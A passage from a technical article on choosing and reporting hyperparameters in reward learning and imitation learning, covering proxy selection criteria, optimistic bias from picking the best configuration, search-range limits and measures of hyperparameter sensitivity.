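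The failure of the imitation return matters most for reward learning, because the learned reward is the most obvious substitute for the true one. In adversarial imitation, each run trains its own discriminator, and the scale of its rewards depends on the hyperparameters. If the learning rate is too low, for example, the discriminator may output 0.5 for every input. With the reward −ln(1 − D), any policy would then earn about 693 over 1,000 steps. Under a better discriminator that outputs 0.1 at each step of a mediocre policy, that policy would earn only about 105. Selecting the configuration with the highest imitation return would therefore favour the first one, even though its discriminator has learned nothing.

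Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the policy's total learned reward by the expert demonstration's total under the same reward function. In three of their five locomotion tasks, the raw total rose and then fell during training while the true return did not. The ratio followed the true return in all five. This is good evidence that the ratio can help choose a checkpoint within a run. Choosing between configurations is harder because each one may produce a different reward function.

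State divergence has limits too, because it needs a sensible distance between states. Hussenot and colleagues had one because their simulators supply coordinates such as joint angles. Camera images would first need converting into some other representation. Chiang and colleagues point out that two neighbouring squares on opposite sides of a wall are close by ordinary distance, though an agent may need many steps to move between them. State divergence also evaluates the policy, so it can't show whether the learned reward would pass a relearning test.

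### Borrowing settings from another task

A user could instead tune on a similar task whose reward is known. Hussenot and colleagues tested every pair of tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert. Averaging their results gives:

| Tested on | Settings chosen on | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | The same task | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
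| Locomotion | Another locomotion task | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Locomotion | A hand task | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Hand | The same task | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Hand | Another hand task | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Hand | A locomotion task | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The averages don't show how much results differed between tasks. For adversarial imitation, settings tuned on Ant scored 1.09 on Hopper, but those tuned on Hopper scored only 0.12 on Ant. On Humanoid, no settings tuned on another task scored above 0.31, compared with 1.10 for settings tuned on Humanoid. Someone who tested only the transfer from Ant to Hopper would have concluded that tuning hardly mattered.

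Similarity between tasks was not a reliable guide either. For adversarial imitation and PWIL, settings from hand tasks did slightly better on locomotion than settings from other locomotion tasks. For behavioural cloning, settings transferred well from locomotion to hand tasks but badly in the other direction. (The paper's text gives these directions the other way round, but its matrix of results supports this reading.)

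Choosing settings by their average score on several tasks helped, and using more tasks helped further. But choosing settings by state divergence on the target task worked better than choosing them by their scores on all the other tasks in the same group. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that different tasks may need different settings, or that a configuration that did well once may have been lucky.

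They conclude that the algorithms are "quite sensitive" to their hyperparameters and may need tuning for each task, but that a proxy can often find settings that are good enough. They recommend choosing settings by state divergence. They also want researchers to select settings using only information that users would have, and to compare algorithms on sensitivity and transfer as well as on their best scores.

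### The best of 20 equal configurations

Any score used for selection, whether it is a proxy or the true reward, becomes too optimistic as a report of the result. Suppose a researcher trains 20 reward models with different settings, and every one of them would order 70% of all possible comparisons correctly. She tests each on 500 held-out comparisons. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

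$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

or about 2 percentage points. Some models will score 68% and others 72% by luck. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so her best model will score about 73.8%. If she reports that figure, she overstates its accuracy by almost four points. If she compares it with a single run of an equally good rival method, her search will appear to have found an improvement.

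The models would probably make many of the same mistakes on the same 500 comparisons, which reduces the inflation to about 2.7 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Using 2,000 comparisons instead of 500 would halve the inflation. Saving checkpoints increases it, because a search over 25 configurations with 20 checkpoints each has 500 candidates, and the best of 500 independent draws is about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller, but a reader who sees "25 configurations" will underestimate the size of the search.

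The usual remedy is to split the data into three sets. The researcher fits the network on the training set, chooses the configuration on the validation set, and scores only the chosen model on the test set. For reward models, all comparisons about one prompt should go into the same set, because otherwise the test set may contain a response the network trained on. In imitation learning, the researcher can choose the configuration using a proxy computed on held-out demonstrations and use the true return only for the final report.

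Testing the selected network on new comparisons corrects for luck in the comparisons used to select it, but not for luck in its training seed. If the researcher intends to use that network, its test score is the right one to report. To support a claim about the configuration, the researcher also needs new training runs with seeds that were not used to choose it.

Malik and colleagues report the highest RewardBench 2 score across hyperparameters and seeds for each combination of base model and data, so these scores probably include some luck. When Hussenot and colleagues used the true return to choose settings, behavioural cloning scored well above the expert on the pen task, although it only tries to copy the expert. They regard this as an artefact of the selection.

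### Whether accuracy predicts the policy

Developers of reward models can choose settings by validation loss or accuracy without knowing the true reward. Even with separate data sets, this helps only if these scores predict how well a policy trained with the reward model will perform.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found early evidence, in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, that the most accurate reward model may not produce the best policy. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, stopping at different points from 2 to 5,730 steps, and used them to train small language models to answer questions. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. The best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy that had trained for a moderate time.

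Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but the way they chose the best policies could also explain why moderately accurate reward models did better. They scored policies at regular intervals and picked the best ones. If many moderately accurate reward models are compared with a single most accurate one, the highest score will probably come from the larger group even if accuracy makes no difference. The scores came from three other reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%, barely better than the best ones being tested. The experiments also covered only one dataset and one family of policy models.

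In a much larger test, Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores were a better guide to how well a reward model selected responses than to how well it trained policies. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and used 113 reward models to select among them. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected. They also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted worse policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones.

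All nine runs in their sweep of learning rates and epochs on the Tulu mixture scored within that range. The gap of almost 14 points between the best and worst runs may therefore have had little effect on a policy. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run over several hyperparameters. This can hide differences between reward models, because one that leads to early over-optimisation is still judged by its policy from before the decline.

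Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty did not remove the effect of a different lineage. A developer who picked the most accurate reward model could therefore end up with a worse policy than one who picked a compatible reward model that was a few points less accurate.

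*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of only producing a number. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Policies trained on them in the same setup both earned steadily rising rewards, but one kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. The reward models differed in size and origin, so the comparison doesn't show what changing the learning rate would do, but it does show that neither benchmark accuracy nor training reward was enough to detect the failure.

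*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.03 between three benchmarks and the performance of policies trained with PPO. All three values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of six reward models without ties. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

Validation accuracy is a reasonable way to reject bad configurations. To choose among the rest, a developer would do better to train a policy briefly on each of several candidates and have people compare the outputs.

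### Checkpoints and training length

Someone who saves a network every 50 epochs and keeps the best one has searched over training length, even if the paper lists a single value for it. Hussenot and colleagues found that choosing a checkpoint by state divergence almost always improved the result unless the task was already nearly solved. The gain was especially large for PWIL on the hand tasks. But measuring state divergence requires running every candidate policy, which is slow and sometimes dangerous on a real robot.

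Two studies tested whether recorded demonstrations are enough to choose settings for cloned policies. These policies have no learned reward, but their developers also lack a true reward to observe. One of the studies, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), tested 82 checkpoints of four policy types in 930 attempts by a robot arm to put a ball in a basket. Lower error on held-out demonstrations went with more success, but only because more training data improved both. Among checkpoints trained on the same amount of data, the error did not predict success.

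Some failures could not appear in the demonstrations. A person giving a demonstration always moves, so held-out error does not measure whether the policy will start moving. Four policies of the same type, each trained on 200 demonstrations with a different seed, had held-out errors that differed by only about 1%, but they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts.

Cowling also scored 700 intermediate checkpoints on the held-out demonstrations. For two of the policy types, validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose to between two and five times that value. Meanwhile, the error in the policies' actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Choosing by loss would have stopped these runs at the first checkpoint. The robot trials covered a single task and mainly used final checkpoints, so they don't show how much this would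 have lowered the success rate.

In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) try to get a better ranking of policies from recordings. They compare a policy's predicted actions with those in successful trajectories. At each step, they measure the deviation δ and set a tolerance η based on how much the recorded actions vary in similar states. The step's score is 1 within the tolerance and e^(1 − δ/η) beyond it. A further rule combines the results for different parts of the robot. They then average the running product of the scores along the trajectory.

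The running product makes early mistakes count for more. Suppose a policy scores 1 on nine of ten steps and 0.2 on the other. The plain average is 0.92 regardless of when the mistake happens. The average running product is 0.84 if the mistake happens at step nine and 0.36 if it happens at step three. After the mistake at step three, the robot may no longer be near the recorded states.

In simulation, Kim and colleagues ranked 12 checkpoints per run, over ten seeds and eight tasks. The table gives the average rank correlation with actual success for three kinds of recording. The off-manifold norm, an earlier method, measures how far an action lies from combinations of the expert's actions in similar states.

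| Criterion | Held-out demonstrations | Successful policy runs | Successful runs with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | −0.10 | −0.47 |
| Mean squared action error | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.30 |

Validation loss on held-out demonstrations was an excellent guide to choosing settings for some tasks and useless for others. The correlation was 0.97 for clearing up a drawer and −0.89 for sorting cans, so a user with a new task would not know whether to rely on it.

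RACE has hyperparameters of its own, including the number of similar states it looks up and the size of its tolerance. Its correlation averaged 0.80 with settings tuned for each task and 0.69 with one shared set. The table's RACE figures also average 0.80, so they appear to come from the tuned version. If tuning means checking the rankings against measured success, it depends on the true reward, and the shared figure is the better guide for someone with a new task. Kim and colleagues recommend using RACE to draw up a shortlist, which the user should still test on the robot.

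## How a search range limits what a study can conclude

Even a perfect selection criterion can choose only among the configurations that a researcher has tried. Call that set S, and write f(s) for the true score of configuration s. The best score in S can't exceed the best score among all possible configurations:

$$\max_{s \in S} f(s) \le \max_{\text{all } s} f(s)$$

A search therefore gives a lower limit on how well a method can do. It also gives a lower limit on sensitivity, because adding configurations to S can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it.

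A sweep over a search range S directly supports statements such as "this was the best result in S" or "results changed little within S". Papers usually go further and claim something about the method, for example that a reward model is robust to the learning rate. Such a claim needs a separate argument that S contains the values that matter.

### Four claims and the range each one needs

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence against it | Range needed |
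|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | At least one configuration does well | Others can't reproduce the result | One good configuration |
| The method fails | No configuration does well | One good configuration anywhere | Every value that a user might reasonably try |
| A beats B | A's best score is higher than B's | A better configuration of B | One good configuration of A, and a range that contains B's best |
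| The method is insensitive | All configurations in a stated range do about equally well | One bad configuration in that range | The whole stated range, including combinations of settings |

The first claim is the easiest to support, although a method that works at only one learning rate in a thousand won't help many people. A claim of failure is much harder to support because it covers configurations that nobody has tried. Ni and colleagues made such a claim when they wrote that AIRL did poorly despite a great deal of tuning, and a reader can't judge it without knowing which hyperparameter values they tried.

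Saying that method A outperforms method B means claiming both that A does well and that B can't do as well. If A wins, a poor search of B's hyperparameters could entirely explain the result, whereas a poor search of A's would make the win more convincing. Researchers therefore need to search most thoroughly on the method they hope to beat, though they usually have more reason to tune their own.

A single counterexample refutes a claim that a method is insensitive to a hyperparameter, just as it refutes a claim that a method fails. But the researcher chooses the search range, and almost any method is insensitive over a narrow enough one. Claims of insensitivity and failure need evidence from the widest ranges.

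### Two reward models at four learning rates

Suppose a researcher compares two ways of training a reward model, A and B, by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. She uses enough comparisons and seeds that chance does not affect the result.

| Learning rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 70 | 64 |
| 3e-6 | 72 | 69 |
| 1e-5 | 71 | 73 |
| 3e-5 | 66 | 74 |

If she tries only the two lowest rates, A wins by 72 to 69. If she adds 1e-5, B wins by 73 to 72, and if she tries all four rates, B wins by 74 to 72.

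The search range can also change her conclusion about sensitivity. Over the three lowest rates, A's accuracy varies by 2 points and B's by 9, so A looks more robust. Over the two highest, A's varies by 5 points and B's by 1, so B looks more robust.

Using one learning rate for both methods would make the comparison worse. A wins by 3 points at its best rate, 3e-6, while B wins by 8 at its best rate, 3e-5. If someone tuned the rate on one method and reused it for the other, the winner would depend on which method they tuned. The averages over all four rates are almost equal, at 69.75 and 70, but they measure how well someone would do by picking one of these rates at random.

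### When the best value is at the edge

A scored best at a learning rate of 3e-6 and lower at the rates on either side. B scored best at the highest rate tried, and its accuracy was still rising there, so its peak is unknown. When the best value is at or near the edge of the range, the usual rule is to extend the range and search again.

A best score at the edge of the search range matters most when it belongs to the losing method. With all four rates, B is already ahead, and trying higher rates could only raise its best score. With only the two lowest rates, B is behind and its best score is at the edge, so the untried rates could reverse the result.

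*Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) is a study of batch size that covered 168,160 trained models. The researchers repeated a search with a new range if its best trial was near a boundary or if no trial reached the target error. They criticise a 2003 paper by Wilson and Martinez because it tried four learning rates per dataset and the best was often the highest or the lowest of the four.

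Shallue and colleagues warn that even when the best value found is inside the search range, a better combination could lie elsewhere. They also point out that repeating a search gives some batch sizes more chances than others.

A best value can be well inside the search range, and so pass the check, even though a slightly higher learning rate would ruin the run. When Shallue and colleagues trained Transformer language models on news text, the settings that trained fastest were typically just short of those that made training diverge. They did not see this with ResNet-50, an image classifier, but the Transformer result means a researcher can't assume that scores fall gradually on both sides of a peak.

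### How many random draws find a good region

In a random search, suppose that good configurations make up a share q of the search space. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − q, so the chance that n independent draws all miss is

$$(1 - q)^n$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - q)}$$

or roughly 3/q when q is small.

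| Share of good configurations | Chance that 13 draws all miss | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% | 14 |
| 5% | 51% | 59 |
| 1% | 88% | 299 |

Orsini and colleagues equated the 95th percentile of their scores with a random search over about 13 configurations because, as the middle row shows, the best of that many draws has about an even chance of reaching it.

Each configuration counts as one draw, however many seeds it is run with, so running 12 configurations with three seeds each gives 36 runs but only 12 chances to hit the good region.

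The share q also depends on the range. If a researcher doubles the range of one hyperparameter and the added half contains nothing good, q halves. Searching more hyperparameters has a similar effect. If five hyperparameters must each fall in the better half of their range, good configurations make up 1/32 of the space, and a researcher needs 95 draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

Widening a range without adding draws can therefore make a false claim of failure more likely. Shallue and colleagues note that some of their own search spaces may have been too wide, which has nearly the same effect as running too few trials.

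### The spacing of the values

Two researchers can both report that they sampled learning rates between 1e-6 and 1e-4 and still have run very different searches. Under uniform sampling, every interval of equal width is equally likely, so the share of draws below 1e-5 is

$$\frac{10^{-5} - 10^{-6}}{10^{-4} - 10^{-6}} = \frac{9}{99} \approx 9\%$$

Log-uniform sampling draws the logarithm of the learning rate uniformly, so on a range from 1e-6 to 1e-4, half the draws fall below 1e-5. With 13 draws, the chance of trying nothing below 1e-5 is 29% for a uniform search and 1 in 8,192 for a log-uniform search. If the best rate were 3e-6, a researcher who sampled uniformly could easily conclude that the method fails in the same range where a researcher who sampled log-uniformly finds that it works.

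A log scale suits learning rates because their ratio matters more than their difference. Adding 1e-6 to a learning rate of 1e-6 doubles every step, while adding it to 9.1e-5 lengthens each step by only about 1%. Other settings may need a different transformation. Momentum is the fraction of the previous update that an optimiser carries into the next one. Under a constant gradient, steps grow to 1/(1 − momentum) times their original size, which is 10 times at 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. To give each tenfold increase equal weight, researchers can sample 1 − momentum on a log scale.

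### Settings that depend on one another

A researcher who varies one setting at a time can reject a good value because the other settings don't suit it.

Adam provides a clear example. Its update for one parameter is

$$-\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, √v is the gradient's usual size, and ε is a constant, often 1e-8, which Adam's designers included only to prevent division by zero. Suppose m and √v are both 0.001. With ε at 1e-8, the parameter moves by about α. With ε at 1, it moves by about a thousandth of α. Someone who raises ε alone will see training almost stop and conclude that the default is best, when a learning rate a thousand times higher might have worked well.

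In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues searched over ε and the ratio α/ε instead of ε and α. In four of their experiments, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude.

PPO has a similar dependence. It collects a batch of experience from several copies of the environment and trains on that batch for several epochs. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, started from the usual Atari settings of eight copies, 128 steps from each, and four epochs. Doubling the epochs lowered performance, but doubling the number of copies as well fully restored it.

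Mayor and colleagues found that extra epochs did less harm when there were more copies, which is evidence that the two settings interact. The recovery alone doesn't prove this, because more copies also helped with four epochs. A study that changed only the number of epochs would have rejected eight, a conclusion that would hold only for small batches.

The reversal over gradient penalties in adversarial imitation seems to have had a similar cause. Sampling all the settings together can find combinations like these, but identifying which setting caused an improvement then takes more analysis.

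### Optimiser rankings that changed with the search

Choi and colleagues tested how far the search space can determine the ranking of methods. They compared optimisers, some of which include others as special cases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient. SGD with momentum is more general and becomes plain SGD when momentum is zero. Adam is more general again, because with a very large ε it divides every gradient by almost the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. With perfect tuning, Adam therefore can't do worse than SGD with momentum, which can't do worse than plain SGD.

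Earlier studies had found otherwise, so Choi and colleagues repeated parts of two of them and then widened the search:

| Earlier study | Tuning only the initial learning rate | Tuning more settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues (2017), image classifier | Adam does worse than simpler optimisers | Four optimisers reach nearly the same error |
| Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019), image classifier | Adam does worse than momentum | Adam beats momentum, which beats SGD |
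| Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019), model of the text of *War and Peace* | SGD does slightly better than Adam and momentum | Adam beats momentum, which beats SGD |

"On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning" suggests that the search space may be the most important single factor behind the optimizer rankings in recent papers. Its experiments covered image classification and language modelling, not reward learning, and used one batch size for each combination of network and dataset. But they are strong evidence that a ranking can come from the choice of which settings to tune.

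The earlier results still hold for what those studies tested. Choi and colleagues treat Adam with ε fixed at its default and Adam with ε tuned as two different optimisers. The first can do worse than momentum while the second does at least as well, so the findings don't conflict.

Reward-learning researchers could use the same kind of logic to check a search without extra runs. Setting the strength of a discriminator's gradient penalty to zero removes the penalty. If researchers tune the strength over a range that includes zero and still get worse results with the penalty than without it, the cause must be luck or an inadequate search. This reasoning applies only when the tuning is thorough. With only ten trials, the simpler method may do better because it has fewer settings to get right.

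### Why equal ranges can be unfair

Both of the earlier optimiser studies gave every method the same range, but a shared range could be centred on the best value for one optimiser and miss the other's. Choi and colleagues object that settings with the same name needn't have similar best values, or even the same units. For example, if a gradient is usually about 0.001, a learning rate of 0.001 moves a parameter by 0.000001 under SGD and by about 0.001 under Adam. In the invented comparison, searching from 1e-6 to 3e-6 for both methods includes only A's peak.

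Choi and colleagues gave each optimiser its own search range. They ran a first set of trials over a wide space, used the results to choose a narrower one, and then gave every optimiser the same number of trials. When they found they had chosen a range badly, they ran more trials to correct it.

With the final ranges, fewer than 20 trials often gave about the same result as the full budget of up to 100. By the random-search formula, 20 independent draws have a 95% chance of finding a good region that fills 14% of the space. The first trials had probably led to final ranges in which good configurations were common.

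Separate ranges also have a weakness, because the researcher's experience influences the first guess at each one. Choi and colleagues admit that they can't easily quantify the effort behind their own first guesses. Someone who has worked on method A for a year knows where to look for its best settings and may know much less about method B, and giving both methods the same number of final trials doesn't remove A's advantage.

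### Retuning for each batch size

Comparing batch sizes raises the same problem, because each may have a different best learning rate. Shallue and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate and momentum separately at each batch size, usually with 100 trials. When they used a schedule for lowering the learning rate, they tuned it the same way.

The best effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by 1 − momentum, tended to rise with batch size. *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020) also found that larger batches tended to need higher learning rates. But two popular rules, which double the rate or multiply it by the square root of two when the batch size doubles, did not hold consistently. In some cases the best effective rate fell as the batches grew.

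A study that tunes the learning rate at one batch size and uses a rule to set it for the others gives the tuned batch size an advantage. Shallue and colleagues argue that this could explain several reports that large batches produce worse networks. They found no evidence that large batches necessarily do so.

The limit on training length also affects a comparison of batch sizes. Shallue and colleagues found that small batches did better when every run had the same number of epochs, and large batches did better when every run had the same number of updates. Reward models usually train for a fixed number of epochs, so a simple comparison would tend to favour small batches.

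This study used SGD and two versions of momentum, whereas many reward models use Adam. The relation between batch size and learning rate may therefore differ for reward models, but that makes retuning more necessary, since nobody can rely on a rule to set the learning rate from the batch size. The extra compute is moderate. Trying three learning rates at one batch size and reusing the best at three others takes six configurations, and trying all three at all four batch sizes takes 12.

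### A sensitivity claim limited to its sampled space

*Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) is a good example of how to limit a claim. It studies offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded behaviour how to reach goals. The recordings have no reward labels, so the algorithms treat states in them as goals. The paper compares four algorithms that use different methods to estimate how much an action helps to reach a goal. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the helpful ones. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the policy favours those actions.

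Töpperwien and colleagues sampled 64 combinations of learning rate and temperature and ran each with five seeds. They drew learning rates log-uniformly from 1e-6 to 1e-2 and temperatures uniformly from 0 to 30. The table covers two of the four tasks. Its last column gives the share of combinations that reached at least 90% of the algorithm's own best success rate.

| Task | Algorithm | Best success rate | Share near the best |
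|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | CRL | 0.83 | 66% |
| | QRL | 0.84 | 59% |
| | GCIVL | 0.74 | 3% |
| | GCIQL | 0.70 | 3% |
| Robot handling objects in a scene | CRL | 0.19 | 3% |
| | QRL | 0.22 | 8% |
| | GCIVL | 0.73 | 41% |
| | GCIQL | 0.87 | 47% |

The best success rates of GCIQL and CRL in the maze differ by only 0.13, but near-best settings are much easier to find for CRL. If the shares of near-best configurations are accurate, a user would need three random draws to have a 95% chance of finding one for CRL, and 95 draws for GCIQL.

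But these shares also depend on the range, so a sensitivity score means little unless the range is reported with it. Suppose every learning rate above 1e-4 were useless for GCIQL in the maze. A study that searched only up to 1e-4 would have covered half the range on the log scale and reported about 6% instead of 3% for the same algorithm.

Töpperwien and colleagues found that the learning rate explained much more of the variation in success than the temperature did. For CRL on a task with a single cube, for example, the learning rate explained 87% and the temperature 2%. But the learning rate had varied by a factor of 10,000 and the temperature from 0 to 30, so they wrote that the figures describe sensitivity "within our sampled search space only" and did not conclude that the learning rate is more important in general.

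The settings they held constant also affected the results. GCIQL normally updates its value estimates by looking one step ahead. When Töpperwien and colleagues changed this to three steps, the share of near-best configurations in the maze rose from 3% to 20%, and the best success rate also rose. GCIQL's apparent sensitivity to the learning rate and temperature was therefore partly due to the one-step updates.

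The training procedure also affected the results. In the main experiments, training had four phases, and every configuration started each later phase from a checkpoint of the previous phase's best configuration. This gave weak configurations a good starting point. When runs continued without these restarts, using three seeds, the share fell from 36% to 14% for QRL and from 5% to 2% for GCIQL, though it was still higher for QRL.

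### What a finite search can support

No search can prove that a result would hold for every hyperparameter value, because there is always another value to try. Experiments in general can't provide proof either, but a researcher can still make it unlikely that an untried value would overturn the result.

Pilot sweeps can justify excluding values from a search. If a reward model's scores barely move at a learning rate of 1e-8 in the planned number of updates, and its training diverges at 1e-3, there is little point in searching outside that range. The pilots need the same batch size and training length as the main runs. An edge check after the main runs shows whether the narrower range still excludes the best value.

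A random search that finds no good configurations can support a limited claim that the method fails. If none of 59 independent draws works, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that good configurations fill at most 5% of the search space. With only 12 failed draws, that upper limit rises to 22%. The method might still work in some smaller region, but a user with a similar budget probably wouldn't find it.

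Choi and colleagues write that their detailed findings should hold only for similar tasks and similar tuning, with tens to hundreds of trials. This kind of restriction can be too narrow. A claim that results are insensitive to learning rates between 9e-6 and 1e-5 would be easy to defend but almost useless. The range should at least include the values people use. For reward models built on language models, Ouyang, Stiennon, Ivison, Aouad and their colleagues chose learning rates between 5e-6 and 1e-5, and Malik and colleagues got their best results in a first sweep at 3e-6. A result that held from 1e-6 to 3e-5 would cover all of these with some room on either side.

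The researcher comparing A and B can report that, within the range she tested, B's best accuracy was two points higher than A's and B's accuracy was still rising at the highest rate. She can't call B insensitive, because its accuracy varied by ten points. She should next run B at 1e-4 to find out whether its accuracy has peaked.

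## How sensitivity and tuning effort are measured

The ten-point gap between B's best and worst accuracy is a crude measure of sensitivity. B's worst score comes from a learning rate nobody would choose, and a wider range would probably include an even worse one. Researchers in general reinforcement learning have developed more useful measures, which quantify how much a method gains from tuning on each task or what result to expect from a given number of trials. Their studies mostly score policies under a known reward, so the measures need some adapting for learned rewards.

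### The cost of using one configuration everywhere

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm sensitive if it needs a lot of tuning in each environment to perform well. They start by putting scores from different environments on one scale. The raw score is the average return during training, which was about 2,300 for a well-tuned agent on HalfCheetah and about 33 on a simulated swimmer. For algorithm ω, environment e and configuration h, the normalised score is

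$$\Gamma(\omega,e,h) = \frac{\hat p(\omega,e,h) - p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e) - p_5(e)}$$

where p̂ is the raw score averaged over seeds, and p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the scores observed in that environment.

They then compare two ways of tuning. One picks the best configuration separately for each environment, and the other picks the single configuration with the best average. Sensitivity is the difference between the two averages:

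$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(\omega,e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(\omega,e,h)$$

Suppose three configurations get these normalised scores on two tasks:

| Configuration | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Tuning for each task gives 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. The best common configuration averages 0.60, so the sensitivity is 0.25. If the researcher had never tried the third configuration, tuning for each task would average only 0.75 and the sensitivity would be 0.15. If she had also tried a fourth that scored 0.85 and 0.75, the best common average would be 0.80 and the sensitivity 0.05. Unlike the gap between best and worst scores, this measure can rise or fall as a search widens. (The example holds the normalised scores fixed.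 In practice, adding or removing configurations would also shift the percentiles.)

The measure also ignores how hard the best common configuration is to find. A method that works at only one learning rate in a thousand has a sensitivity of zero if that rate is best on every task. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 3e-6, two epochs gave the highest score on all three combinations of base model and data, so the sensitivity to training length across those three is zero. Yet on one of them, training for two epochs instead of one raised the score by 3.5 points. The number of epochs can therefore matter even though nobody needs to retune it for each of the three combinations.

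### How many settings need retuning

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even though one needs a single setting adjusted for each task and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It starts from the best common configuration, h*, and lets some hyperparameters take different values in different environments. The dimensionality is the smallest number of hyperparameters that have to vary for the average score to reach 95% of its fully tuned value:

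$$d = \min\ \#\{\,i : h^e_i \ne h^*_i \text{ for some } e\,\} \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_e \Gamma(\omega,e,h^e) \ge 0.95 \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(\omega,e,h)$$

In the first example, the fully tuned average is 0.85 and the threshold is about 0.81. If tuning only the learning rate for each task raised the average from 0.60 to 0.82, the dimensionality would be 1, no matter how many other settings the method had.

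Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants of it that normalise some quantity inside the algorithm. One reason to normalise is that rewards differ in scale between environments, so removing the scale should let one learning rate work in all of them. For each algorithm, they tried five values of each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 configurations, and ran each configuration 200 times in each of five simulated-robot environments, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

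Several variants normalise the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than what the policy usually does. These variants improved tuned performance but also increased sensitivity. Sensitivity is the tuned average minus the common average, so the change in the best common configuration's performance is the change in tuned performance minus the change in sensitivity. The last column of the table gives this difference.

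| Variant | Average when tuned for each environment | Sensitivity | Average of the best common configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage normalised within each minibatch | Higher | Higher, by less | Higher |
| Advantage divided by a running range of returns (two versions) | Higher | Higher, by more | Lower |
| Value targets compressed logarithmically | Lower | Possibly slightly higher | Lower |
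| Observations normalised (two versions) | Little change | Possibly slightly lower | Unclear |

Dividing the advantage by a running range would improve results for someone who tunes for every environment but worsen them for someone who wants one configuration for all environments. If a paper reported only tuned scores, the method would appear to suit both.

The second measure is also useful for comparing the two versions of this variant. They had similar sensitivities, but the version that puts a lower bound on the range performed better when only one or two hyperparameters could vary between environments.

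The results depend on several choices. Adkins and colleagues excluded configurations that diverged in more than 10% of their runs and averaged the others over their remaining runs, so a configuration that diverges in 9% of its runs is not penalized for those failures. They warn that adding easy environments can make an algorithm look less sensitive, and that the spacing of the grid affects both measures. When they dropped each environment in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO.

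### What to expect from a given number of trials

Both of these measures assume that the researcher has searched the whole grid. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, ask instead what someone with a smaller budget should expect. Suppose a researcher has run N configurations drawn at random and recorded a validation score for each. The expected best score from n random draws is

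$$\mathbb E[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\left[\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\right]$$

where P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of the N scores that are at most v. All n draws score at most v with probability P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ, and all of them score below v with probability P̂(V < v)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that the best draw scores exactly v.

The nine reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on the Tulu base and mixture can serve as an example, although their settings came from a grid rather than random draws. The second column of scores leaves out the three runs at the highest learning rate, 2e-5.

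| Number of draws | Expected best score, all nine runs | Expected best score, six runs without 2e-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| 5 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
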